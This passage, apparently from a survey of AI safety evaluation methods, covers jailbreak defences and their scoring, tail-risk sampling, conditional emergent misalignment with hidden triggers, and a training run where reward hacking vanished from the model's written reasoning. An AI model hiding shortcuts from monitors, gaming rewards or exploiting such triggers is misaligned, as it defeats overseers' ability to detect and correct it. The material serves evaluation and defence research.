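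Zou and colleagues' measurements indicate that their defence breaks the model only on certain subjects, a narrower effect than their stated aim of removing its ability to produce harmful outputs. On one harmful text, the states of the original and defended models stayed close at layer 5 and separated sharply from layer 10 onward, layer 10 being one of the two they had trained on. The early layers evidently still process the text much as before, and the later ones must distinguish harmful text from harmless text for the disruption to be selective. These measurements don't show how much of the knowledge survives.

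The researchers also tested a defence that left the model's weights unchanged. They trained a small classifier to read the model's internal states, and whenever it detected harm, software replaced the reply with a refusal. Without any change to the model, the average attack success rate against Mistral over five conditions fell from 80.6% to 14.3%, close to the 11.2% for circuit breakers. The classifier faced an easier test, however, because the attackers did not know about it.

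Disruption can spread to harmless prompts. In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) measured what they call the benign garble rate, the share of replies to harmless prompts that are gibberish. With circuit breakers on Llama-3-8B, none of their 2,000 attack prompts succeeded, but the model garbled 77.1% of its replies on OR-Bench, a benchmark that tests for excessive refusal. Common measures of usefulness barely showed the damage. MMLU accuracy fell by only 1.6 percentage points, and the refusal rate on OR-Bench even improved, falling by 48.6 points, presumably because gibberish doesn't count as a refusal.

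Wertheizer and colleagues compared rival methods with their own, which garbled no outputs. A circuit breaker is also most likely to misfire on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, so the figure for everyday use should be much lower.

### Two defences with the same score

In this invented example, an evaluator attacks two defended models with the same 100 harmful requests and reads every reply. The evaluator then tries a different kind of attack and asks some harmless questions on the same subjects.

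| | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| Usable harmful answers | 4 | 4 |
| Standard refusals | 93 | 8 |
| Incoherent replies | 1 | 82 |
| Fluent replies with nothing usable in them | 2 | 6 |
| **Attack success rate** | **4%** | **4%** |
| Success rate of a different attack | 61% | 7% |
| Harmless questions answered coherently | 96% | 41% |

Defence A taught the model to refuse, and the score stayed low only because the first attack was poor at getting past the refusal. Defence B holds up against both attacks, but it breaks the model on a whole subject. Neither result looks like removal, because a model that had never learned the material would mostly give fluent replies with nothing usable in them, and it would still answer the harmless questions.

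Diversity scores would separate A from B, since refusals resemble each other and gibberish may vary widely in wording, but they would not have predicted that A would fail against the second attack. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) say in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, that attack success varies with the attacker's access, the number of attempts, the judge and the defence settings, so the 4% figure is incomplete without those details.

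### Searches that stall

Research on image classifiers had already run into this problem. A slight change to a picture can make a classifier give it the wrong label. Most searches for such changes follow the gradient, which indicates how to alter each pixel to increase the error. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference. Seven appeared strong because their gradients were missing, random or otherwise useless to a search, so searches failed to find errors that were still there. Searches adapted to each defence defeated six of the seven completely, cutting their accuracy to 9% or less, and defeated the other partly.

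The other two defences, both forms of adversarial training, did not depend on blocking the attacker's search, but attacks still reduced their accuracy to 47% and 15%.

Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that a search has stalled. One is that an attacker with full access to the network does worse than one without it, and another is that allowing larger changes does not raise the success rate. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) also says it is hard to tell whether a defence has reduced errors or only made them harder to find. Other researchers came to treat the list as a sufficient test, but *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) warns that it misses some cases.

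A similar check works on language models. The adversarially trained Mistral gave harmful replies to 16.5% of requests with no attack, more than twice the 7.8% under the attack it had been trained against. An attacker could send the plain request, so 7.8% understates how often a determined attacker would succeed. Training had probably taught the model to refuse prompts that resembled that attack.

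The comparison with images has limits. A classifier's error is a wrong label, so the image defences had no dangerous knowledge to erase, and circuit breakers were not designed to block a search. But Athalye and colleagues make a point that applies to both, which is that one successful attack is enough to refute a defence, while failed attacks can't prove that none would succeed.

### Making harmful output useless

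A developer may be content to make harmful output unusable, even if the model keeps the underlying knowledge. Someone who asks for dangerous instructions and receives gibberish has nothing to act on, and a company that promised only to prevent harmful answers has kept its promise. This is a legitimate goal, but the disruption must not affect harmless requests, and it must withstand the attacks that the company's users can make.

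Replies under attack can also be fluent but useless. Wertheizer and colleagues noticed that models defended with their method often gave such replies, which they call hollow compliance. The replies described invented devices or turned into safety advice halfway through. The researchers argue that such a model has lost the ability to write harmful text that works in practice. Their results on two 14-billion-parameter models count against this. Attacks on the models' numerical inputs still succeeded 40–88% of the time, so much of the harmful capability had survived. Those attacks require access to the weights, so they matter less for a model that users can reach only through a chat window.

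Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Honeypots*, train for useless failures directly. A honeypot here is a reply that looks harmful but wouldn't help anyone, such as malware instructions that begin by telling the reader to tap the Ctrl key three times. Training makes both honeypots and real harmful answers less likely, and adds a preference for the honeypot if the model is going to fail anyway:

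$$L_{\text{pref}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(s(y_{hp}) - s(y_h) - m)\big)\big]$$

Here $s$ is a reply's average log-probability per token, $y_{hp}$ is the honeypot, $y_h$ is the harmful answer, $m$ is a margin, $\beta$ sets the strength of the preference, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss is small once $s$ is higher for the honeypot than for the harmful answer by at least $m$.

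Standard judges hardly distinguished real harmful answers from honeypots. One of them, HarmBench, flagged 96.2% of the real answers and 90.6% of the honeypots. A stronger model, told to look for usable guidance and discount honeypots, flagged 78.2% of the real answers and 36.1% of the honeypots. Human raters found the honeypots much less useful to an attacker, though not useless, scoring them 1.50 out of 4 on average, compared with 3.38 for the real answers.

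Adding honeypots to existing defences lowered the attack success rate, averaged over four judges, in seven of eight settings. In a test on Qwen-3 8B with an attacker that adapts to its target, combining honeypots with circuit breakers lowered human ratings of how usable the replies were from 1.95 to 0.84. On Llama-3 8B, however, the same combination raised average attack success from 47.4% to 54.6% and the rate of usable harmful replies from 12.7% to 20.0%. The researchers think this happened because they had tuned the settings against a different attack.

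In another experiment, attack success rose while usable harm fell, so choosing a model by attack success alone would have meant choosing the more harmful one. With the strongest preference for honeypots, 66.4% of attacks succeeded by HarmBench's measure, compared with 58.1% without the preference. But the ratio of usable replies to flagged ones fell from 58% to 43%, so usable harmful replies fell from roughly 34% of attempts to 29%.

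Honeypot training did not consistently help against attackers who optimised directly for usable content. We would expect this result if training had made usable answers less likely without removing them.

### Judges that misread broken text

The score also depends on who does the judging. These are Simko and colleagues' results for Llama-3 8B against the adaptive attacker, without honeypots:

| Judge | No defence | Circuit breakers |
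|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 98.5% | 98.0% |
| JailJudge | 90.8% | 40.7% |
| HarmBench | 83.9% | 38.1% |
| StrongREJECT | 76.8% | 24.7% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard (usable content only) | 66.3% | 12.7% |

The defence did almost nothing according to WildGuard, but prevented four-fifths of the usable replies according to GPT-OSS-Safeguard. Some of the gap is legitimate, because the judges apply different definitions of harm, and some may come from judging errors on incoherent text.

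Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found such errors after fine-tuning chat models on ordinary tasks. Models fine-tuned on multiple-choice science questions began to answer safety questions with single characters too, and the judge Llama Guard marked many of these replies as unsafe. For Qwen-3-8B, the share of replies flagged rose from 6.8% to 35.8%. The model had largely lost the ability to reply in sentences, but the judge's score made this look like a loss of safety. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting perplexity, a measure of how improbable another language model finds the text, alongside safety scores.

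Circuit breakers, a type of adversarial defence, can make a model's replies incoherent. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) suggests, but does not test, that this may make judges even less reliable. One result from Simko and colleagues is consistent with that. On Qwen-3 8B, under attacks on the model's numerical inputs, circuit breakers with honeypots cut the HarmBench judge's figure from 68.0% to 14.6% but raised the WildGuard judge's from 57.0% to 95.1%. Incoherent replies could explain the split, but so could honeypots that fooled only one of the judges.

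Automated judges also misclassify coherent replies. *A Coin Flip for Safety* collected human labels for 6,642 replies to attacks that StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful. The human labellers agreed with StrongREJECT in only 1,437 cases. On a balanced subset, four other judges did little better than chance, and averaging their scores didn't solve the problem. The filtering left out the obvious refusals, so the judges would do better on an ordinary mix of replies. The labellers counted an attempt to comply as harmful even if the instructions wouldn't work, so they could have marked a honeypot as harmful where Simko and colleagues' raters would call it unusable.

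A judge that correctly marks gibberish as harmless still doesn't distinguish a broken model from a safe one, so evaluators need to count incoherent replies separately, on both harmful and harmless prompts.

### Lower entropy and more harmful outputs

Nahin, Askari and colleagues (2026), in *Less Diverse, Less Safe*, report that low diversity goes with danger. They studied systems that generate several candidate replies and select one, and measured the entropy of the tokens across the candidates. Lower entropy went with a higher attack success rate in all four models for which they give correlations:

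| Model | Correlation between entropy and attack success |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −0.84 |
| Llama3.1-8B | −0.72 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.68 |
| Gemma3-27B | −0.61 |

The correlations can't establish the researchers' conclusion that reducing diversity makes these systems less safe, because the researchers selected prompts both to lower entropy and to steer the model towards compliance. Entropy fell and attack success rose as the search progressed, but the steering alone could account for the extra harmful replies. In successful attacks, entropy fell by only about 2–5% on average. The researchers take this as a sign of how sensitive the systems are, but it could equally mean that most of the effect came from something else.

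A comparison with an older attack supports the same conclusion. The older attack left entropy roughly constant, yet with eight candidates per prompt, both methods succeeded more than 97% of the time on Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B. The older attack did worse on the other two models, so lower diversity may still contribute there. The success rates are also uncertain because the scoring was based on set phrases in the reply, so it could count gibberish or replies that only appeared to comply as successes.

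Shen and colleagues treated low entropy as a sign of learned safety and measured the model's confidence at each token. Nahin and colleagues instead measured the mix of tokens across several replies, so both results can be right. A cleaner test of whether low diversity causes harm would keep the prompts fixed, vary the diversity of the candidates by some other means, and have people read the selected replies.

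## Testing with many samples and altered contexts

An evaluator who sees no failures in a model's ordinary replies can sample more replies to the same prompt or change the prompt. Neither test alters the model's weights. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that most safety evaluations focus on finding new prompts and sample only one or a few replies to each.

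### The chance of seeing a rare reply

Suppose a model gives a harmful reply to a certain prompt with probability $p$. If the draws are independent, the chance that $k$ replies are all harmless is $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of seeing at least one harmful reply is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If a model gives a harmful reply to a prompt with probability $p = 0.0001$, an evaluator has a 0.1% chance of seeing one in ten samples, 9.5% in 1,000 and 63% in 10,000, even though 10,000 samples contain one harmful reply on average. The evaluator would need about 30,000 samples to be 95% sure of seeing one. A service that answers a million such prompts a day would give about 100 harmful replies a day. Preference training tends to leave small risks like this because it scales down the probability of a harmful reply without reducing it to zero.

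Angell and colleagues measured how much a test misses when it checks only one reply per request. They gave five safety-trained chat models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, with no attack added. For each request, they generated one reply with greedy decoding, then sampled 10,000 more at temperature 1. The benchmark's judge, a small fine-tuned model, scored every reply from 0 to 1, and they counted a score of 0.75 or more as harmful. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful reply.

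| Model | One greedy reply | 10,000 sampled replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The ranking of the models also depended on the number of samples. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B did until about 1,000 samples per request, and to more requests after that.

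For example, suppose model A gives harmful replies 90% of the time to five requests out of 100, and practically never to the others. Model B does so 90% of the time for one request and 0.1% of the time for sixty others. If each request gets one reply, A gives 4.5 harmful replies on average and B gives about one. After 10,000 replies to each request, A has failed on five requests and B on 61. B is safer when each user asks once, but A is safer against someone who can keep asking. The 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B therefore measures what a persistent user can obtain, and the model's failure rate on a single try is far lower.

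Luo and Gowda (2026) recommend much smaller samples in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*. They found about three replies per prompt revealed most of the harmful behaviour they could observe, and further replies added less. But they never drew more than five replies, and five draws have a 0.05% chance of catching a failure that occurs once in 10,000. They also used small models, including one with half a billion parameters, and labelled the replies with simple heuristics. Three samples may be enough for a routine check on common failures, but the study could not have detected most of the failures that Angell and colleagues found.

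Greedy decoding may not always give the same reply to the same prompt. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, explain that computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions slightly changes the result. That order may change when a server processes the prompt alongside different users' prompts. If two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the reply can change with it. This variation is no substitute for sampling, because it matters only at near-ties, and most rare harmful replies begin with tokens that are much less probable than the top one.

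### Importance sampling

Drawing 10,000 replies to each of 313 requests means generating and judging more than three million replies per model. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling, an old statistical technique for estimating rare events. They draw replies from an altered model that gives harmful replies more often, then correct for the alteration. For harmful requests, the procedure is as follows:

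1. Record the original model's internal states on 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, at the tokens just before its reply begins. The difference between the two averages is a direction associated with refusal.
2. Partly remove that direction from the model's internal states while it writes, which makes it refuse less often.
3. Keep the altered model close to the original by blending the two models' token probabilities, and by letting the original take over after a certain number of tokens.
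4. Use a tenth of the requests to choose the strength of these adjustments.
5. Draw $k$ replies from the altered model and have the judge mark each one as harmful or harmless.
6. Weight each harmful reply by how likely the original model was to write it, compared with the altered one, and take the average.

Let $P$ be the original model's probability for a reply, $Q$ the altered model's, and $h$ the judge's verdict, which is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The estimate for a prompt $x$ is

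$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P(y_i \mid x)}{Q(y_i \mid x)}\,h(y_i)$$

On average, the weights correct exactly for the alteration. If the original model produces a reply with probability $P$ and the altered model produces it with probability $Q$, the estimate counts the reply $P/Q$ times if it is harmful and ignores it otherwise. A harmful reply's expected contribution is therefore $P$. This works only if the altered model can produce every harmful reply that the original can. Blending in some of the original's probabilities guarantees that.

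Suppose the original model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 draws. The altered model does so 20% of the time, and each harmful reply is 2,000 times as likely as before. About 100 of 500 draws from the altered model will be harmful. The evaluator counts each as 1/2,000, for a total of about 0.05, and divides by 500 to get the original model's rate of 0.0001. With 500 draws from the original model, the evaluator would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful reply.

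In this ideal case, ordinary sampling would need about 1.25 million draws for an equally precise estimate. Angell and colleagues report a much smaller reduction in samples, of 10 to 20 times, which is still enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. In practice the weights differ from reply to reply, and a few large ones can dominate the average. Stronger steering produces more harmful replies to count, but it also moves the altered model further from the original, which makes the estimate noisier.

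For most requests, estimates from 1,000 weighted samples agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary ones. But the comparison left out requests for which ordinary sampling found no harmful replies, so it could not check the smallest estimates. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate was five in a trillion, which is too low to confirm by ordinary sampling. Ordinary sampling is also imprecise when harmful replies are rare. Ten in 10,000 are compatible with any true rate between about 0.05% and 0.18%.

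The same approach worked for flattering the user and inventing facts, two failures that arise from harmless questions. Angell and colleagues used 20 leading questions for each. They used a second score to exclude incoherent replies. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer of the two failures.

The method requires access to the model's weights, so an outside evaluator with only chat access can't use it. Angell and colleagues tested it on single exchanges with models that do not reason before answering. They describe how to extend it to reasoning models and longer conversations, but have not done so.

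### When the judge is wrong

The judge's errors matter more as failures become rarer. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, a perfectly safe model sampled 10,000 times per request would appear to fail at least once on 63% of the requests. Importance sampling does not correct this, because it relies on the judge's verdicts and so estimates how often the judge would flag the model's replies.

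*A Coin Flip for Safety* used human labels to show that the StrongREJECT judge makes errors on replies to attacks. Replies to plain requests should be easier to judge, since most are short refusals. If the judge wrongly flagged replies from all five models at the same rate, false alarms could explain at most 17.9% of requests for any model, because that is the total share flagged for Olmo-3-7B. They could explain all of Olmo's failures, but not most of Llama-3.1-8B's. The judge might still misread one model's style more often than another's. When failures are rare, few replies are flagged, so people can check them by hand.

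### What a rare harmful reply shows

A single genuine harmful reply disproves the claim that a model never gives one under the tested settings. It is stronger evidence of suppression when a model without the capability would be less likely to produce it by chance. In the invented test on Ilse Marrant, the model that had never learned her birthplace named Ostend once in ten replies. A correct procedure is much harder to guess. If it has eight independent details, and a model without the knowledge has a one in ten chance of getting each right, that model would get them all right once in 100 million replies on average. An evaluator who sees the full procedure once in 10,000 replies therefore has strong evidence that the model still has the knowledge.

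This argument requires someone to check that the reply is correct. A reply that only sounds dangerous is weaker evidence, as the honeypot experiments showed. For facts the model was meant to forget, a measure called leak@k counts revealing answers across repeated samples, but evaluators still have to compare the results with a reference model to tell real leaks from a few lucky guesses.

Many of the StrongREJECT requests don't depend on secret knowledge. One asks how to write a deceptive email that tricks people into revealing their banking details, and any capable language model can write persuasive email. A model fails these requests by complying, and the rare harmful replies show that safety training made compliance unlikely but not impossible. Even a rate of one in 10,000 may be too high for a service with a billion users.

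Tests that find no failures are harder to interpret. Under Scholten and colleagues' bound, 10,000 harmless replies to a prompt are still consistent with a failure rate of three in 10,000, and a suppressed failure could easily be rarer than that.

### Small changes in wording

Rewording a request can greatly change a model's failure rate. Angell and colleagues had the language model Grok-3 write 25 versions of each of 309 harmful requests. The versions contained no attack and generally kept the original meaning, much as different users might ask the same thing. Yet some changed the estimated probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude.

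When Llama-3.1-8B was asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful reply was about one in eight million. When the request was reworded to ask for the leading method of encouraging "xenophobic stances", the estimate was 28%. That was the worst of the 25 rewrites, so a typical one would have changed the probability by less. But an evaluator who tested only the original wording, even with millions of samples, would have concluded that the model was almost perfectly safe on the subject.

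In another case, the estimate for Qwen2.5-7B was zero for the original request and 14% for its worst rewrite. The zero presumably means only that none of the altered model's samples counted as harmful. Importance sampling can therefore miss failures too, if the altered model doesn't produce the relevant replies.

Angell and colleagues also used the estimates to predict the worst case among requests they had not yet examined. Let $F(\tau)$ be the share of requests whose probability of a harmful reply is at most $\tau$. The chance that at least one of $n$ new requests exceeds $\tau$ is

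$$1 - F(\tau)^n$$

They estimated $F$ from 30% of the rewrites, and it predicted the worst cases in the other 70% well. But they split the rewrites at random, so almost every original request would have had versions in both groups. The result shows that the method can predict risk for new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier than predicting it for new subjects.

Differences between contexts also affect how an evaluator should spend a fixed number of draws. Let $p_c$ be the failure rate in context $c$ and $\bar p$ the average over all contexts. An evaluator who picks a fresh context for every draw finds a failure with probability $1-(1-\bar p)^k$. One who picks a single context and makes all $k$ draws there finds it with an average probability of

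$$\mathbb{E}_c\big[1-(1-p_c)^k\big] \;\le\; 1-(1-\bar p)^k$$

The inequality holds because $(1-p)^k$ is a convex function of $p$. Suppose a model fails 20% of the time in one context out of 100 and never in the others. A thousand draws, each in a freshly chosen context, have an 86% chance of producing the failure, while a thousand draws in one randomly chosen context have about a 1% chance. If the failure rate is the same everywhere, the two plans are equally likely to reveal it. Measuring the rate in a particular context still requires repeated draws, and fresh contexts help only if some of them contain the cue that triggers the failure.

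### Emergent misalignment that depends on cues

Evaluators may have little idea which cue to include. The clearest evidence comes from research on emergent misalignment, where a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour also behaves badly on unrelated subjects. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 by fine-tuning models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice, although the fine-tuning data covered neither subject.

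Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested three proposed remedies for misalignment: mixing the bad training examples with harmless ones, training on harmless examples afterwards, and adding an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem appropriate. All three greatly reduced misalignment on standard questions, in many cases to zero. But the researchers could bring it back with prompts that resembled the training data, so the failure was conditional.

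In the first experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and drew 100 answers to each at temperature 1, repeating the procedure with three separately trained models. To alter the context, they added an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, which resembled the coding data but didn't ask for anything harmful. The table shows how many answers were misaligned.

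| Insecure code in the mix | Model | Standard questions | With the coding-style instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 20% | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

For GPT-4o, raising the share of insecure code from 20% to 90% increased the rate of misaligned answers in the coding context by less than three percentage points. Harmless data therefore had a large effect on where the misalignment appeared but much less on how often it appeared there. Even training on a mix with 5% insecure code led to some misaligned answers under the coding instruction.

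A second dataset was more uniform, consisting entirely of recipes. Recipes for fish dishes contained a poisonous ingredient, and the others were normal. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix in which 20% of the recipes were poisonous, then asked pairs of questions that differed only in whether they mentioned the sea or fish:

| Question | Generic version | Sea or fish version |
|---|---|---|
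| Feeling bored on a trip | 0% (road trip) | 8.7% (fishing trip) |
| Making a quick buck | 0% | 4.3% (in the maritime industry) |
| Historical guests for a dinner party | 0% | 1.4% (seafood dinner) |

The researchers selected these three pairs from eight, so the pairs don't give an average rate. Zero in 100 answers to one question is also consistent with a true rate of up to 3%. But none of the eight generic questions drew a misaligned answer, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Standard safety tests don't include questions about fishing trips, and an evaluator who didn't know about the recipes would have had no reason to add any.

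### Later training and inoculation

Training on harmless examples afterwards worked much better than mixing them in, but some misalignment remained. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. Its rate of misaligned answers to the standard questions fell almost to zero. With the coding instruction, the rate was 0.41%, about ten times higher, while the original GPT-4o's rate under the same instruction was zero. Finding this failure takes many samples as well as an altered context, because an evaluator who used the right instruction but drew only 100 answers would miss it about two times in three.

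The third remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the bad training examples and leaves it out when the model is in use. This is meant to tie the bad behaviour to the instruction, so that the model behaves normally without it. Dubiński and colleagues found that other instructions could also bring the behaviour back, including some that asked the model to be honest. The same instructions did not produce misalignment in the original GPT-4.1 or in a version trained on secure code.

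Inoculation can strengthen a conditional failure. In one experiment, the training data included 90 answers to personal questions. These answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography, and all came with an unusual formatting instruction. Without inoculation, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler in 31% of replies to prompts with that formatting. The researchers then inoculated ten models by adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training. When tested without this instruction, seven of the ten gave the name in at most 1% of replies. With it, the rate was close to 100% in the nine models they analysed further.

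An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also raised the rate of Hitler answers substantially. Another instruction, to be funny when roleplaying, produced rates from 0% to 90% in models that differed only in their random starting conditions. A different inoculation instruction worked much better, and the Hitler answers came back only when the prompt used very similar wording. The triggers are hard to predict, and results from one inoculation experiment may not carry over to another.

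The problem may arise partly because the models learned from replies they hadn't written. To test this, the researchers had GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B deliberately answer trivia questions wrongly, then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on each set of answers with the same inoculation instruction. When they repeated that instruction at test time, 11.6% of answers to the standard questions were misaligned after training on GPT-4.1's own answers (on-policy training), compared with 21.6% after training on Qwen's. The on-policy version also showed no misalignment under an instruction with similar wording but a harmless meaning, or under one that asked for right answers.

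On-policy training roughly halved the triggered failure in GPT-4.1. It also helped considerably with DeepSeek-V3.1 but not with Qwen3-32B, so it isn't a dependable remedy. Including written reasoning in the training examples also helped. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate under the repeated instruction was 18.4% in the original off-policy experiment, 6.3% when the examples came from a reasoning model with the reasoning removed, and 3.1% with the reasoning left in.

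Dubiński and colleagues call these small fine-tuning experiments a toy setting, but a result from Anthropic suggests that the problem also occurs in more realistic training. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied models that had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues report that later safety training on chat prompts removed misalignment from chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent. Inoculation reduced misalignment by 75 to 90% in the same setting, much more than the small experiments would suggest. Dubiński and colleagues think on-policy training, written reasoning and the milder nature of the cheating contributed to the difference.

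Dubiński and colleagues did not measure output diversity in these experiments, so it may have narrowed, but other standard checks did not detect the failure. The fish-recipe model answered TruthfulQA as accurately as the original GPT-4o, whereas earlier models with unconditional misalignment had become less accurate. A diversity score averaged over ordinary prompts would probably have missed the failure too, because if one prompt in 1,000 contains the cue, the other 999 almost entirely determine the average.

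The mixed-data models were trained on both kinds of example together, so they may have learned a tendency tied to coding from the start. We therefore can't assume that the harmless data suppressed a general tendency they already had. In the experiment with later training, the model was broadly misaligned before it was trained on the harmless conversations, and the remaining failure was the part that this training did not remove. An evaluator would see much the same pattern in either case, with clean answers to standard questions and misaligned ones in the coding context.

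### Shortcuts missing from written reasoning

A failure can also disappear from the part of the output that evaluators read while becoming more common elsewhere. Developers look in a model's written reasoning for signs of reward hacking, which means taking a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task properly. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) showed that a weaker model, GPT-4o, could detect a stronger model's reward hacking by reading its reasoning, and that this could be far more effective than checking only the stronger model's actions and outputs.

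Such monitoring depends on the model continuing to mention its shortcuts. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally covered the written reasoning as well. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), wording about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during training, but features of the solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

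As a rough calculation, suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 silently and 89 openly. If the total rose in line with the features of the solutions, the model would take 126 at the end, about 46 silently and 80 openly. Silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while open ones would have fallen by only a tenth. The wording about shortcuts fell much more than that, which suggests that the model also wrote less about the shortcuts it still mentioned. This calculation assumes that the features track the true number of shortcuts.

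Google also examined a comparable run in which the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which supports the explanation that the penalty caused the fall. The evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any released model, so the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere. An evaluator who counted only the mentions would have reported a 61% improvement in a model that was probably taking more shortcuts than before. Google cites this as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

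## Comparing an unlearned model with one that never saw the data

Sampling shows how often a model still gives an answer that a developer tried to erase, but that rate means little without a baseline, because even a model that never learned a fact sometimes guesses it. In the invented test on Ilse Marrant, for example, one such model named Ostend. If the developer did remove the fact, the unlearned model should give it about as often as a reference model does. The reference is usually a model retrained without the forget set, but retraining is practical only for small models or small fine-tuning datasets.

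### Why zero is the wrong target

Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) made this point early in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, where they tried to make small image classifiers forget some of their training images. They noted that anyone can infer some properties of pictures they have never seen. If the rest of a dataset consists of faces, the erased pictures probably show two eyes each. They define forgetting as successful when nobody can extract more about the erased images from the network than from one trained without them.

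In one experiment, researchers made a network that recognised ten celebrities unlearn 100 photographs of one of them. A network retrained without those photographs mislabelled only 15.3% of them, because it had learned the person's face from other pictures. When the researchers removed every photograph of the person, the retrained network mislabelled them all. A crude method that deleted the network's output for that person gave a 100% error rate in both cases, which was right only in the second.

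Another method trained the network on random labels for the erased images. This made its predictions on those images about as uncertain as random guesses, while the retrained network's predictions were less uncertain. An attacker could use this difference to pick out the erased images, so trying to hide them could reveal more than the original network did. Golatkar and colleagues called this the Streisand effect, after the singer whose lawsuit over a photograph of her house made the photograph famous.

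Cong, Song and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*, apply the same reasoning to language models. Training a model to refuse is correct only if a model trained on the retain set alone would refuse, and training it to be completely uncertain is correct only if that model would be. Suppose the reference model gives a set of replies a total probability of $\rho$, and unlearning pushes that probability down to $\alpha$ or less, where $\alpha < \rho$. Then

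$$\mathrm{TV}(p_{\text{ref}},\, p_{\text{unlearned}}) \ge \rho - \alpha$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of replies. The proof is short, because the penalised set is itself one of the sets compared. If an ignorant model would name Ostend in 10% of its replies, a model that never names it differs from ignorance by at least 10 percentage points.

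### The most revealing of k replies

To measure leakage over repeated attempts, Reisizadeh and colleagues score each reply from 0 to 1 for how much it reveals. Their measure, leak@k, is the expected highest score among $k$ sampled replies to the same question:

$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(S_1,\dots,S_k)\big]$$

If every score is either 0 or 1, this is the chance that at least one of the $k$ replies reveals the answer. They use the highest score because an average can hide large changes. For a model unlearned with NPO, average leakage on the TOFU authors was 19.0% under greedy decoding and 20.5% under sampling, because two larger changes nearly cancelled out. On the questions the model had passed under greedy decoding, 10.7% of sampled replies leaked, while on the ones it had failed, the rate fell from 100% to 62.4%.

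An evaluator could draw exactly $k$ replies and record the highest score, but the result would vary a lot from one run to the next. Reisizadeh and colleagues instead draw a larger number, $n$, and average over every possible choice of $k$ replies from them. If $c$ of the $n$ replies leak, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\text{leak@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of choices that contain no leaking reply. Suppose one reply in 200 leaks and $k$ is 128. A random choice of 128 replies misses the leaking one with probability 72/200, or 0.36, so the estimate is 0.64. For scores between 0 and 1, they sort the replies from the lowest score, $s_{(1)}$, to the highest, $s_{(n)}$, set $s_{(0)}$ to 0, and compute

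$$\widehat{\text{leak@}k} = \sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(s_{(j)}-s_{(j-1)}\big)\left(1-\frac{\binom{j-1}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right)$$

Both estimators are unbiased, so they are right on average over many repetitions, but a single estimate can be far off. If a model's true leak rate on a question is one in 200, its true leak@128 is 0.47. A sample of 200 replies will contain no leak 37% of the time, giving an estimate of 0, and exactly one leak another 37% of the time, giving 0.64. Two or more leaks give at least 0.87. The estimates become useful when an evaluator averages them over hundreds of questions. When Reisizadeh and colleagues repeated the evaluation of one model 25 times on 400 questions, the standard deviation stayed below 0.007 at every $k$.

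### Scores on fictional authors

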